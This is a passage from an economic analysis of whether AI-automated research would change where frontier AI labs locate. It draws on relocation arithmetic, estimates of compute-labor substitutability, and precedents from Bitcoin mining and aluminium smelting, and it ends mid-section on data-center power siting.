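None of this evidence measures researchers directly. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London when it announced the hub, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, and the 200 employees it reported there a little later also included engineering, customer support, policy and sales staff. Some of the San Francisco leases have little to do with research on models. *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive took 115,000 square feet downtown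 in November. A fast-growing company needs more salespeople even if agents do its research, and the offices might have been even larger without automation. But the leases do rule out the possibility that labs had already begun to leave the clusters because agents made the clusters unnecessary.

### Moving 300 people instead of 3,000

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab with 3,000 research staff wants to leave the Bay Area. One in five refuses to go, and moving each of the others costs $1 million in extra pay and expenses. Now suppose instead that AI agents have taken over enough work for 300 people to direct the same research, and that one in five of them also refuses. In both cases, the research is worth $30 billion a year and the staff are spread evenly across 100 specialties.

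| | Staff of 3,000 | Core of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| People who refuse | 600 | 60 |
| People who move | 2,400 | 240 |
| Cost of moving them | $2.4 billion | $240 million |
| Research value per person per year | $10 million | $100 million |
| People in each specialty | 30 | 3 |
| Chance of losing at least one whole specialty | practically zero | 55% |

Moving the smaller lab costs a tenth as much. If everyone were interchangeable, each lab would lose a fifth of its research, or $6 billion a year, until it found replacements. But each person who refuses to move costs the smaller lab $100 million a year, compared with $10 million for the larger one.

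The smaller lab is more fragile because people aren't interchangeable. It loses a specialty if all three people in it refuse, whereas in the larger lab all thirty would have to refuse. If each person has a 20% chance of refusing, the smaller lab loses a given specialty with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Across 100 specialties, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. This assumes that people decide independently, but close colleagues often leave together, which would make losing a whole specialty more likely.

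The smaller lab can spend its savings on persuading researchers to move. Cutting the refusal rate from 20% to 8% would reduce its chance of losing a specialty to about 5%. With the larger lab's budget of $2.4 billion, it could pay each of the 276 people who moved about $8.7 million. It could also fill some vacancies from among the 2,700 people it no longer needs, if they have the judgment the work requires. But rivals would bid for researchers too, since someone worth $100 million a year to one lab is presumably worth a lot to another nearby.

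A small core of researchers is easier to move as a group, but a few individuals gain something close to a veto over the move. The lab could let those people stay in a San Francisco office and work with the agents remotely. It would then keep staff and property in California, and with them some of the legal ties it might have wanted to cut.

### Partial automation and near-full automation

While agents do most of the engineering and people still choose and judge the work, researchers probably influence a lab's location about as much as they did before. The lab has fewer people to move, but it depends more on each of them, and they still benefit from working in a cluster. That cluster doesn't have to be in San Francisco. A lab with a large research office in London or New York could shift work there and lose less than it would by starting somewhere new. Better coding agents alone wouldn't do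 much to change the researchers' influence. Jones and Tonetti call slowly improving tasks the "weak links" of an economy. When they freeze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do.

Labs would have less need to be where the researchers are once agents could also choose the questions and judge the results, and that might happen quite suddenly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, because then they can run as a single block. A lab whose agents can design, run and analyze an experiment still needs a person to pick the question and judge the answer. Small improvements in the agents would change little until they could run the whole chain without her. A lab could therefore keep hiring in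 expensive cities until quite late, then need far fewer researchers within a short time, with years left on its leases.

Under near-full automation, Marshall's reasons would mostly stop applying to research. There would be little skilled labor to pool, and the know-how would be in files the lab already owned. The few people left would be those with authority over the lab, who would do things like approve training runs and answer to the board. They might still prefer San Francisco for personal reasons. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario, its chief executive, were born and raised there. But the lab would lose little research if they lived somewhere else.

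## Does compute replace people as the scarce input?

A lab whose agents do the research still needs chips to run them and more chips to test ideas. Automation could therefore make compute the scarce input instead of people. How far it does so depends on how well thinking and computing can substitute for each other in AI research. Economists have tried to measure this, with little success so far.

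### How people and chips combine

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much a given set of inputs yields. The one used here is F(K, L), where F is the effective research effort a lab gets from K and L together. K is experimental compute, the chips a lab uses to test ideas rather than to do final training runs or serve customers. L is cognitive labor, the thinking that goes into choosing, designing and interpreting the tests.

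The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ%. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At 0 the lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers. The usual formula is

Fʳ = γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

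and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 gives 1/F = ½(1/K + 1/L), and σ = 2 gives √F = ½(√K + √L).

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, and AI then gives it a hundred times as much labor but no more compute for experiments. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of additional labor could more than double it.

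Each value has a decent argument behind it. Better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas and can learn a lot from small tests, so more thinking can make up for fewer chips. But researchers eventually have to test an idea at scale, and more thinking can't replace that test.

### Two estimates that disagree

The main attempt to measure σ at frontier labs comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. They inferred σ from what the labs bought. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade, and a lab that can easily swap one for the other should have responded by using a lot more compute per person. The equation they estimated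 is

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant,

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. They assumed that AI did none of the thinking before 2025, so all the labor in the data is human.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between people and compute, at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. But this version of the equation doesn't account for the growth of frontier models. A test that was realistic for a 2019 model may be of little use for understanding a 2024 model, and a realistic one now takes far more compute. They therefore also estimated a version that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable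 from zero, and a value near zero would make people and frontier experiments close to perfect complements.

Both versions start from the fact that labs came to spend more on compute relative to wages. The first version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell, so labs spent relatively more on the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when they can substitute. The second uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because the models kept growing. By that measure, labs spent relatively more on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

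The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error doesn't affect their estimates of σ. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong because their assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant.

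The second estimate has a slightly deeper problem, because its equation controls for training compute. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so this holds research compute fixed too, and only headcount can vary in the ratio K/H. The −0.10 therefore shows only that, for a training run of a given size, relative prices had little to do with how many people a lab employed. It doesn't show that a lab can't replace experiments with thought.

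The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, much of the wage data comes from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips each lab used is partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran, and the second estimate did stay close to zero or below it. But the first fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onwards. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which is slightly below 1 and would make compute and labor complements.

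An older estimate lies between the two. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson studied published computer-vision models and related each model's performance to the compute behind it and to a measure of its authors' research records. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1. But their method relies on an approximation that works best near σ = 1, so they might have missed a value far from 1. Academic vision papers are also a poor guide to a lab that spends billions of dollars a year.

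A cleaner test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and measure what they produce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but admit that it would be expensive. Their coauthors include Whitfill and Wu, whose earlier findings the paper calls inconclusive. As a much cheaper option, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

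### Could a lab keep improving on the chips it has?

The value of σ matters for location partly because it affects whether a lab must keep adding chips. If AI could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of chips, a lab would have little need for new data centers, or for the states and utilities that make them possible. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in people, compute or other outside inputs. More capable models find better algorithms, which make the next models more capable.

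The loop sustains itself only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given capability) and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third is how much research productivity rises with each extra point on that index. Given the first two numbers, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

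Nobody has measured the third number directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over those 16 points, comes to 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would come to only about 4% a point. But these figures are averages over a period in which the models went from barely useful to very useful, so the latest points probably add more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

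On these numbers, a lab that wants to maintain its pace still has to keep adding people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold the loop back. Three are kinds of compute: experimental compute, training compute, and inference compute, which runs trained models, including those that do research. The other two are data and, if agents continue to lack research taste, human labor.

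*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the same loop by splitting research into tasks. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

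Tadepalli estimates a rate of return for efficiency and another for capability, both of which have to be above 1. He gets 1.07 for efficiency, because it has been growing slightly faster than the labs' staff, and 3.45 for capability. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency has the lower return, which it does in 80% of the simulations.

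If the ordering is right, an automated lab is more likely to run short of AI labor, which it gets from chips and better software, than of people for the tasks that AI can't do. That would favor compute as the next scarce input. But the capability figure rests on the doubtful assumption that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for AI. Tadepalli takes the task lengths from 96 tasks that METR uses to test models. Picking a good research question might take an experienced person only an afternoon, yet agents still lack the judgment to do it well. The model also leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so we can't tell from it whether a lab would run out of chips for experiments before chips for agents.

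### When labor runs on chips

The production function treats labor and compute as separate inputs, and for human researchers they are. They stop being separate once AI does the research. For an AI that can do everything a human researcher does, Whitfill and Wu write total labor as

L = H + A·K_inf/c.

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, c is the compute it takes to run one AI researcher, and A is algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab has 300 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,200 AI researchers. Its labor is 1,500, and AI supplies 80% of it. If the lab loses half its inference chips but keeps all its people, its labor falls to 900.

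The effect on location appears when such a lab loses part of one input, as it might in a move. The figures in this example are invented. Compute and labor have equal weights, each starts at 1, and losing compute reduces both experiments and agents. Before automation, all the labor is human, so losing half the people reduces research effort to 0.67 of its old level if σ is 0.5, or 0.73 if σ is 2. Losing half the compute has the same effect.

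If AI supplies 80% of the labor, losing half the staff only reduces labor from 1 to 0.9, which leaves research effort at about 0.95. Losing half the compute halves both the experiments and the number of AI agents, so labor falls to 0.6 and research effort to about 0.55. Losing half the staff would hurt this lab about as much as losing 6% of its chips. If one researcher in five refused to move, the lab would lose about 2% of its research effort, compared with 10% or 11% before automation.

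These results are almost the same for either value of σ, even though σ greatly affected how much a lab gains from extra labor. The effect of a small loss depends only on the weights. Compute has its own weight of 0.5 plus 80% of labor's 0.5, for a total of 0.9, and people have the remaining 0.1. The value of σ only affects how these weights shift as the loss grows. If AI supplied all the labor, halving compute would halve research effort whatever the value of σ. The weak evidence on σ is therefore less of a problem for the argument about location than for forecasts of how fast AI will improve.

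The assumption that AI can do everything a person does matters a lot more. Under it, the lab could lose all its researchers and keep almost 90% of its research effort, which is hard to believe of any lab today. Tadepalli's model offers a way to add tasks that only people can do. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and X the labor that AI supplies. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and people work only on the tasks AI can't do, then

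1/L = α²/X + (1 − α)²/H.

With X = 0.8, H = 0.2 and α = 0.8, labor is 1, as before. Losing half the people now reduces labor to 0.83 instead of 0.9, because AI can't fill in for them. Losing half the compute still reduces it to 0.6, since people can go back to tasks that the agents had taken over. The table adds a harder case, in which AI has the same capacity but can do only half the tasks. Each entry is the research effort left after the loss, as a share of its starting level. Where there are two numbers, the first is for σ = 0.5 and the second for σ = 2.

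| | Lose half the people | Lose half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| AI supplies 80% of labor and can do every task | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Same AI capacity, but it can do 80% of tasks | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Same AI capacity, but it can do 50% of tasks | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

In the last row, people matter almost as much as they did before automation, because half the work stops without them and the agents' spare capacity can't make up for it. Losing every researcher would be disastrous, and would reduce research effort to zero if σ were 0.5. The rows with human-only tasks also treat people as interchangeable, so they understate the loss if the people who leave are the few with the best judgment.

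It is hard to say which row is closest to a real lab, but OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday give a rough range. AI would have supplied about 76% of the research labor there if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, and about 24% if it were worth a tenth as much. Even at 24%, and with no human-only tasks, losing half the compute would leave less of the research effort (0.64 to 0.68) than losing half the people (0.77 to 0.80).

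Labs seem to be using compute for a growing share of their research labor. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share could still be small if it started from a tiny base. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the OpenAI figure, could find no data on how much any lab spends on inference for research.

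Better algorithms, by contrast, would make a lab less dependent on compute for running its AI researchers. If A doubles, the lab can run the same number of them on half the chips. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, the same improvement makes training runs and research runs more productive in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run on a given number of chips stays the same. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier would still need a lot of chips for testing, even if its AI researchers needed very little compute.

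### What labs pay for

Equal weights kept the arithmetic simple, but labs' accounts suggest that compute already weighs more than people. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute cost more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The spending shares below come from Epoch AI's figures.

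| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

Epoch AI based the Anthropic column on press reports and called it somewhat speculative. Anthropic's prospectus has since given a lower share for compute. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The other $5.32 billion covered staff and everything else, so compute cost at least about 1.4 times as much as people.

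Anthropic's compute bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the figure a year earlier. Serving customers took at most 27% of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Compute made up about 53% of total costs, slightly less than in 2025, based on the half-year revenue and operating loss in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Sales and marketing costs had grown sixteenfold.

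Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models labs release, used a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Another Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, put the share at 10% for OpenAI in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, the K in the production function.

If labs divide their budgets to get the most research for their money, their spending shares can be used to estimate the weights. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research and training compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times. This suggests a weight on compute of 0.7 or slightly more, compared with the 0.29 to 0.44 that Besiroglu and colleagues derived from computer vision. With a weight of 0.7, and still no automation, losing half the staff leaves research effort at 0.77 to 0.83 of its original level, while losing half the compute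 leaves it at 0.59 to 0.63. So losing compute probably already reduces research more than losing staff does, and automation would widen that gap.

But a large bill doesn't prove scarcity. A lab might pay little for something it can't do without, and the salary of a researcher with rare judgment can understate how much the lab would lose if she left. The evidence that compute is short comes from Anthropic's filing, where the company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." It also runs its compute as a single pool for all workloads, so chips running experiments aren't available to serve paying customers. This is the company's own account, in a document written to sell shares, but it fits the size of its orders.

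### Depending on chips without living near them

Labs already work far from their data centers, so needing more compute wouldn't by itself keep a lab's headquarters where it is. In the example, a lab that moved its offices and lost a fifth of its researchers but kept all its compute would lose about 2% of its research effort, while a lab that moved and lost access to half its compute would lose about 45%. Automation makes losing researchers in a move less damaging to a lab's research, and losing compute more damaging.

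A lab that lost its compute would also struggle to replace it quickly. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it, and Amazon and Google are investors too. Reuters reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the coming years. It would still owe that money if all its researchers moved to another country, and it would need the computing power even more if agents had replaced most of those researchers.

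## How have industries that need power more than people responded to rules?

If a frontier lab comes to depend on chips and electricity more than on researchers, it will resemble some older businesses that put their plants where the power is. Two of them, Bitcoin mining and aluminium smelting, offer evidence on how such firms respond to rules. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the European Union has priced carbon emissions since 2005, which raises its smelters' electricity bills.

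### What draws a plant to a place

In 1909, the German economist Alfred Weber published a theory of where industries settle, translated into English as *Alfred Weber's Theory of the Location of Industries* (1929). He started with the point between a factory's mines and its market where transporting materials and product costs least. Materials that lose weight in production pull that point towards the mine. Coal is the extreme case, since none of its weight ends up in the product. Cheaper labor in another town can draw the plant away, but only if the saving on each ton of product exceeds the extra cost of transport.

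Weber measured this pull with a labor coefficient, which is an industry's labor cost per ton moved, counting both the product and the materials that come from particular places. It was about 1,500 marks for corsets, 55 for pottery and 1.30 for raw beet sugar. Suppose a town offers labor 10% cheaper, and moving a ton one kilometer costs 0.05 marks. The corset maker saves 150 marks a ton, enough to pay for 3,000 kilometers of extra transport. The same discount would pay for 110 extra kilometers for the pottery and only 2.6 for the sugar factory.

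When machines take over work, labor costs fall and the plant usually needs more fuel and materials. Both changes lower the coefficient. If machines halved the pottery's labor costs and doubled the weight it moved, the same discount would draw it less than 30 kilometers. Weber therefore expected mechanization to move industries away from cheap labor and back to the places with the lowest transport costs.

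But on balance, he thought cheap labor was attracting plants from farther away than before. Steam had cut freight rates to between a quarter and a twentieth of their old level, and few industries had increased the weight they moved by as much. In a later book on industrial location, Michael Webber likewise argues that labor and clustering became the main factors as transport got cheaper, and that tax policies and location incentives have not mattered much in the long term.

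In Weber's time, a plant that ran directly on a waterfall had to stand beside it, and moving there paid off if the savings on power exceeded the added cost of transport. A data center has almost no transport costs to weigh against cheaper power, because a lab's data and products are files, which are easier to move than electricity. Weber's reasoning therefore predicts that as labor's share of costs falls, power will matter more to where a lab puts its machines, but it gives the lab's remaining staff no reason to move with them.

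Weber's theory can also cover rules, though he didn't use it that way. A place with weaker rules affects where firms locate in the same way as a town with cheap labor.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the network rewards whoever finds a correct one. The number of guesses per second, called the hash rate, measures the network's computing power. A miner needs machines, electricity and an internet connection, but very few staff.

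China had 75.53% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019 (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). In June 2021 the government ordered miners to stop, but China's share was already falling well before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*), so the ban can't explain the whole decline. The shares below come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, with the Chinese figure for April as reported by Verdict.

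| Share of world hash rate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The Bitcoin network's total hash rate, a measure of its computing capacity, fell by 38% in June and hit its low on June 27. By December 21 it had almost returned to its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Some of the recovery came from machines that miners had shipped out of China, but it's impossible to tell from hash rate alone how much came from those and how much from new machines that would have gone to Texas or Kazakhstan anyway.

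Within the United States, more than half the mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests cheap electricity, available hosting space and favorable state laws as possible reasons. Kazakhstan was less reliable. Its hash rate peaked in October 2021, then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners. Miners who had left China to escape a ban soon faced these new restrictions, partly because so many had arrived at once and the grid was weak.

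Some miners stayed in China. Reported Chinese mining jumped from nothing in August to 22% of the world total in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so many miners probably never stopped and instead hid their location over the summer by routing their connections through other countries. They then grew more confident and went back to Chinese relays, where they also lost less revenue to delays. Underground miners used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. By January China's share came to about 40 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, more than the whole United States had in June.

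That episode also shows how far to trust the table. The data come from a few mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards, and the pools report where their members appear to be. The Centre knew of no significant mining in Ireland or Germany, yet the data gave the two countries a combined 9% of the world's hash rate in August and 5% in January, after China had reappeared. Other countries' August shares are probably too high as well, because some miners who seemed to be there were still in China. The growth of American mining is better supported, because the US share kept rising after the hidden miners reappeared in the data.

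The ban was also much harsher than most rules, because a miner who obeyed it and stayed lost the whole business. Even so, about a fifth of the world's mining was still in China seven months later. Miners could break the rule instead of moving, at least if their machines were easy to hide.

### Aluminium and the price of carbon

Aluminium smelters are harder to move. A smelter dissolves alumina, a refined ore, in a molten bath and runs a large electric current through it. Each tonne of metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours, and electricity makes up 35–50% of production costs, according to *Carbon Leakage in the Primary Aluminium Sector* (Sartor, 2012). Alumina is roughly another third. That leaves 15–35% for everything else, including labor, so under Weber's theory, smelters should be near cheap power.

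Many aluminium smelters are in places with cheap electricity. Iceland, which has abundant hydropower, made an estimated 750,000 tonnes in 2025, more than the 660,000 tonnes made in the United States, according to Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*. Canada, whose smelters are mostly in Quebec and run largely on hydropower, made 3.3 million tonnes. The five Gulf producers, which rely on gas, accounted for about 8% of world output in November 2025, based on industry figures from Mysteel (2025). But cheap electricity doesn't fully explain where smelters are built. China makes about 61% of the world's aluminium, and Sartor names closeness to growing markets as another reason for new plants.

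Europe's aluminium smelters were in decline long before they faced a carbon price. Between 1989 and 2005, 21 of them closed in the countries that then made up the EU, and only two opened. The EU's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2005, requires power stations to hold allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit, and the stations pass much of the cost on to their customers. The scheme didn't cover smelters directly until 2013, so before then they received none of the free allowances that protected steel and cement. This makes aluminium a good test of carbon leakage, the movement of production and its emissions to places without a carbon price.

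Forecasters expected a large effect. If an allowance costs €20 and adds €10 to the price of a megawatt-hour, a tonne of aluminium costs €150 more to make. One forecast that Sartor cites put the rise at 11.5% of operating costs, and another predicted that both British smelters would close almost at once at an allowance price of only €15.

Sartor then used trade data from 1999 to mid-2011 to test whether the EU's net imports of aluminium rose with the carbon price, controlling for industrial demand, the exchange rate and, in some versions, coal or gas prices. In every version, the carbon price either had no statistically significant effect or was linked to lower net imports. Higher coal and gas prices were linked to higher imports. The foreign producers that sold most to Europe ran largely on hydropower or had long-term power contracts, so higher fuel prices hurt them less. Sartor reports that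 the IEA's *Climate Policy and Carbon Leakage* also found no significant effect for 2005 and 2006.

This is weak evidence that rules don't cause plants to move, because European smelters had little reason or ability to react quickly. In the scheme's first two years, only about 18% of their capacity bought electricity at market prices. The rest had long-term contracts, mostly signed before the scheme began. A smelter also can't easily cut back for a few months, because the metal freezes in its pots and repairs can take up to a year. Some owners were waiting to see how much state aid they would get. One told Sartor that receiving none would probably be the deciding factor in whether to keep the plant open.

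Later studies cover years when more of those contracts had run out. *Does european primary aluminum sector is exposed to carbon leakage?* found negligible leakage overall, but more towards the end of the period it studied. Thran (2023), in *EU emission trading and aluminium imports*, found a clear effect in the scheme's fourth phase, which began in 2021. A 1% rise in the allowance price was associated with a €1.12 million increase in net aluminium imports. But Thran controlled only for industrial demand, and European gas and electricity prices rose sharply in those years, so the estimate may include some of the effect of fuel prices that Sartor had separated out. It also rests on few observations from that phase.

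The carbon price probably sped up a decline that expensive power was already causing, and it may have mattered more as power contracts expired and allowances became more expensive. Losing a power contract can close a smelter even where no environmental rule applies. The Mozal smelter in Mozambique shut down in March 2026 after it failed to get a competitive long-term power deal, according to USGS's *Aluminum in December 2025* (2026).

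American tariffs show a similar delay in the other direction. The United States put a 25% tariff on aluminium imports in March 2025 and doubled it for most countries by June, partly to increase domestic capacity. Capacity didn't change that year and output fell slightly. Two companies have since agreed to build a 750,000-tonne smelter in Oklahoma, which USGS (2026) expects to start production before the end of the decade. Dubai's Emirates Global Aluminium will own 60% of it. The tariff may have helped attract the plant, though both companies already had separate plans to build one.

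Cheap power can also come with risks that a smelter can't be moved away from once it is built. During the Middle East conflict of 2026, a smelter in Qatar cut output to about 60% of capacity because its energy supply was disrupted. Attacks damaged plants in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirati owner estimated that full repairs could take a year.

### How far a frontier lab resembles either industry

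Bitcoin miners could leave China quickly because their machines didn't depend on one another. A miner could put a few hundred in a shipping container, plug them in wherever there was power and start earning, without an export license or nearby customers. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips working as one machine over a fast network, so a lab that moved half the chips from a site could not run half of its largest training job at each end. A lab sending chips abroad may also need an export license.

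Inference is the part of a lab's work that most resembles Bitcoin mining. AI agents that read, write code and analyze results can run on separate groups of chips in different places, and so can small experiments. If automation shifts a lab's computing from training toward running agents, more of its work would be easy to spread out or move. The export rules would still apply to the chips, but a lab could rent capacity already abroad.

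A large AI site is closer to a smelter in size and permanence. The planned Oklahoma smelter would draw about 1,300 megawatts around the clock, assuming it uses 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Abilene site to have 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Both also depend on long contracts that make it expensive to leave early.

AI data centres are less sensitive than aluminium smelters to the price of electricity and more sensitive to delays, including delays from safety reviews. As a rough illustration, suppose Abilene pays $50 a megawatt-hour and its estimated capital cost of $31.2 billion is spread over five years. Its computing equipment would use about $360 million of electricity a year, against $6.2 billion for the capital. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by about 5%, compared with 35–50% for a smelter. Each month the finished site stood idle would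 waste about $520 million of capital, more than that equipment's electricity for a year. A lab therefore has good reason to pay extra for power that is available soon, and a small carbon tax or a cheap hydropower deal is unlikely to decide where it builds.

Some lessons from the two industries still apply despite these differences. A rule can change where companies build next without moving their existing plants. If no plants leave in the first few years, that is poor evidence that the rule has no effect, because owners may be waiting for contracts to end. The wait could be shorter for frontier labs than for smelters, since chips go out of date within a few years and labs keep adding sites. An early sign of regulatory flight would be a lab putting its next large site under weaker rules while it kept using its existing sites.

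Unlike the hidden miners, a lab couldn't conceal a campus like Abilene, but it might not need to, because a regulator who can see the building still can't see which experiments are running inside. Rules that depend on where a particular computation takes place would be hard to enforce because the people doing the work also report where it happens, which is also why the Cambridge data went wrong.

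Neither industry had to prove that its work was safe before starting. For a lab that can pass such a test, the requirement would be more like the carbon price, and the evidence from aluminium suggests that its cost would matter less than other considerations, such as how soon power is available. A lab that can't pass would be closer to the position of the Chinese miners, but its machines would be far harder to move.

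## Where can the data centers and their power go?

A frontier lab can't easily move a finished data center campus, but it keeps adding new ones, and each has to go somewhere with enough electricity. The largest planned sites will each draw at least a gigawatt, which is the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and few grids have that much to spare.

### What a large site needs

Most operators want a connection to the grid, and getting one is usually their biggest problem. The utility has to study whether the grid can carry the load, and a site outside a city often needs new transmission lines. Data centers also need large transformers, which take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. New data centers wait about three years for a connection in California, five to seven in the United Kingdom, up to seven in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands,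 according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

An operator can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner. The AI company xAI runs its Colossus site in Tennessee partly on about 460 megawatts of turbines. But the power costs more than grid electricity in most markets, large turbines now take two to three years or longer to arrive, and one of the biggest manufacturers is sold out through 2028. On-site gas also works better for hundreds of megawatts than for gigawatts, so most operators use it only until the grid connection is ready.

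A site also needs fiber-optic links, cooling, and permits for land use, construction and air pollution, but these needs are easier to meet. A hot climate adds little to the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that cooling a site worth about $10 billion would cost $60 million more over its life in a hot climate than in Finland.

Data centers used to be spread out to be close to their users. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that new AI sites cluster where there is renewable power, a mature grid, good fiber, a cool climate and stable policy. The researchers used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news coverage, so their results partly reflect the reasons companies give in public.

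### Why research can run far from anyone

Distance matters most when a person is waiting for an answer. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers and back. That delay could be annoying in a spoken conversation, but it makes no difference to a training run that lasts for weeks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also treats training as far less tied to a location than serving users. It is a scoping paper for a research project that Google's charitable arm helps fund.

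Research agents can also run far from the lab, because they work for the lab rather than for a customer waiting for a reply. If an agent spends four hours on an experiment, sending its instructions from another continent adds almost nothing to the total time.

### Where the chips are, and what a delay costs

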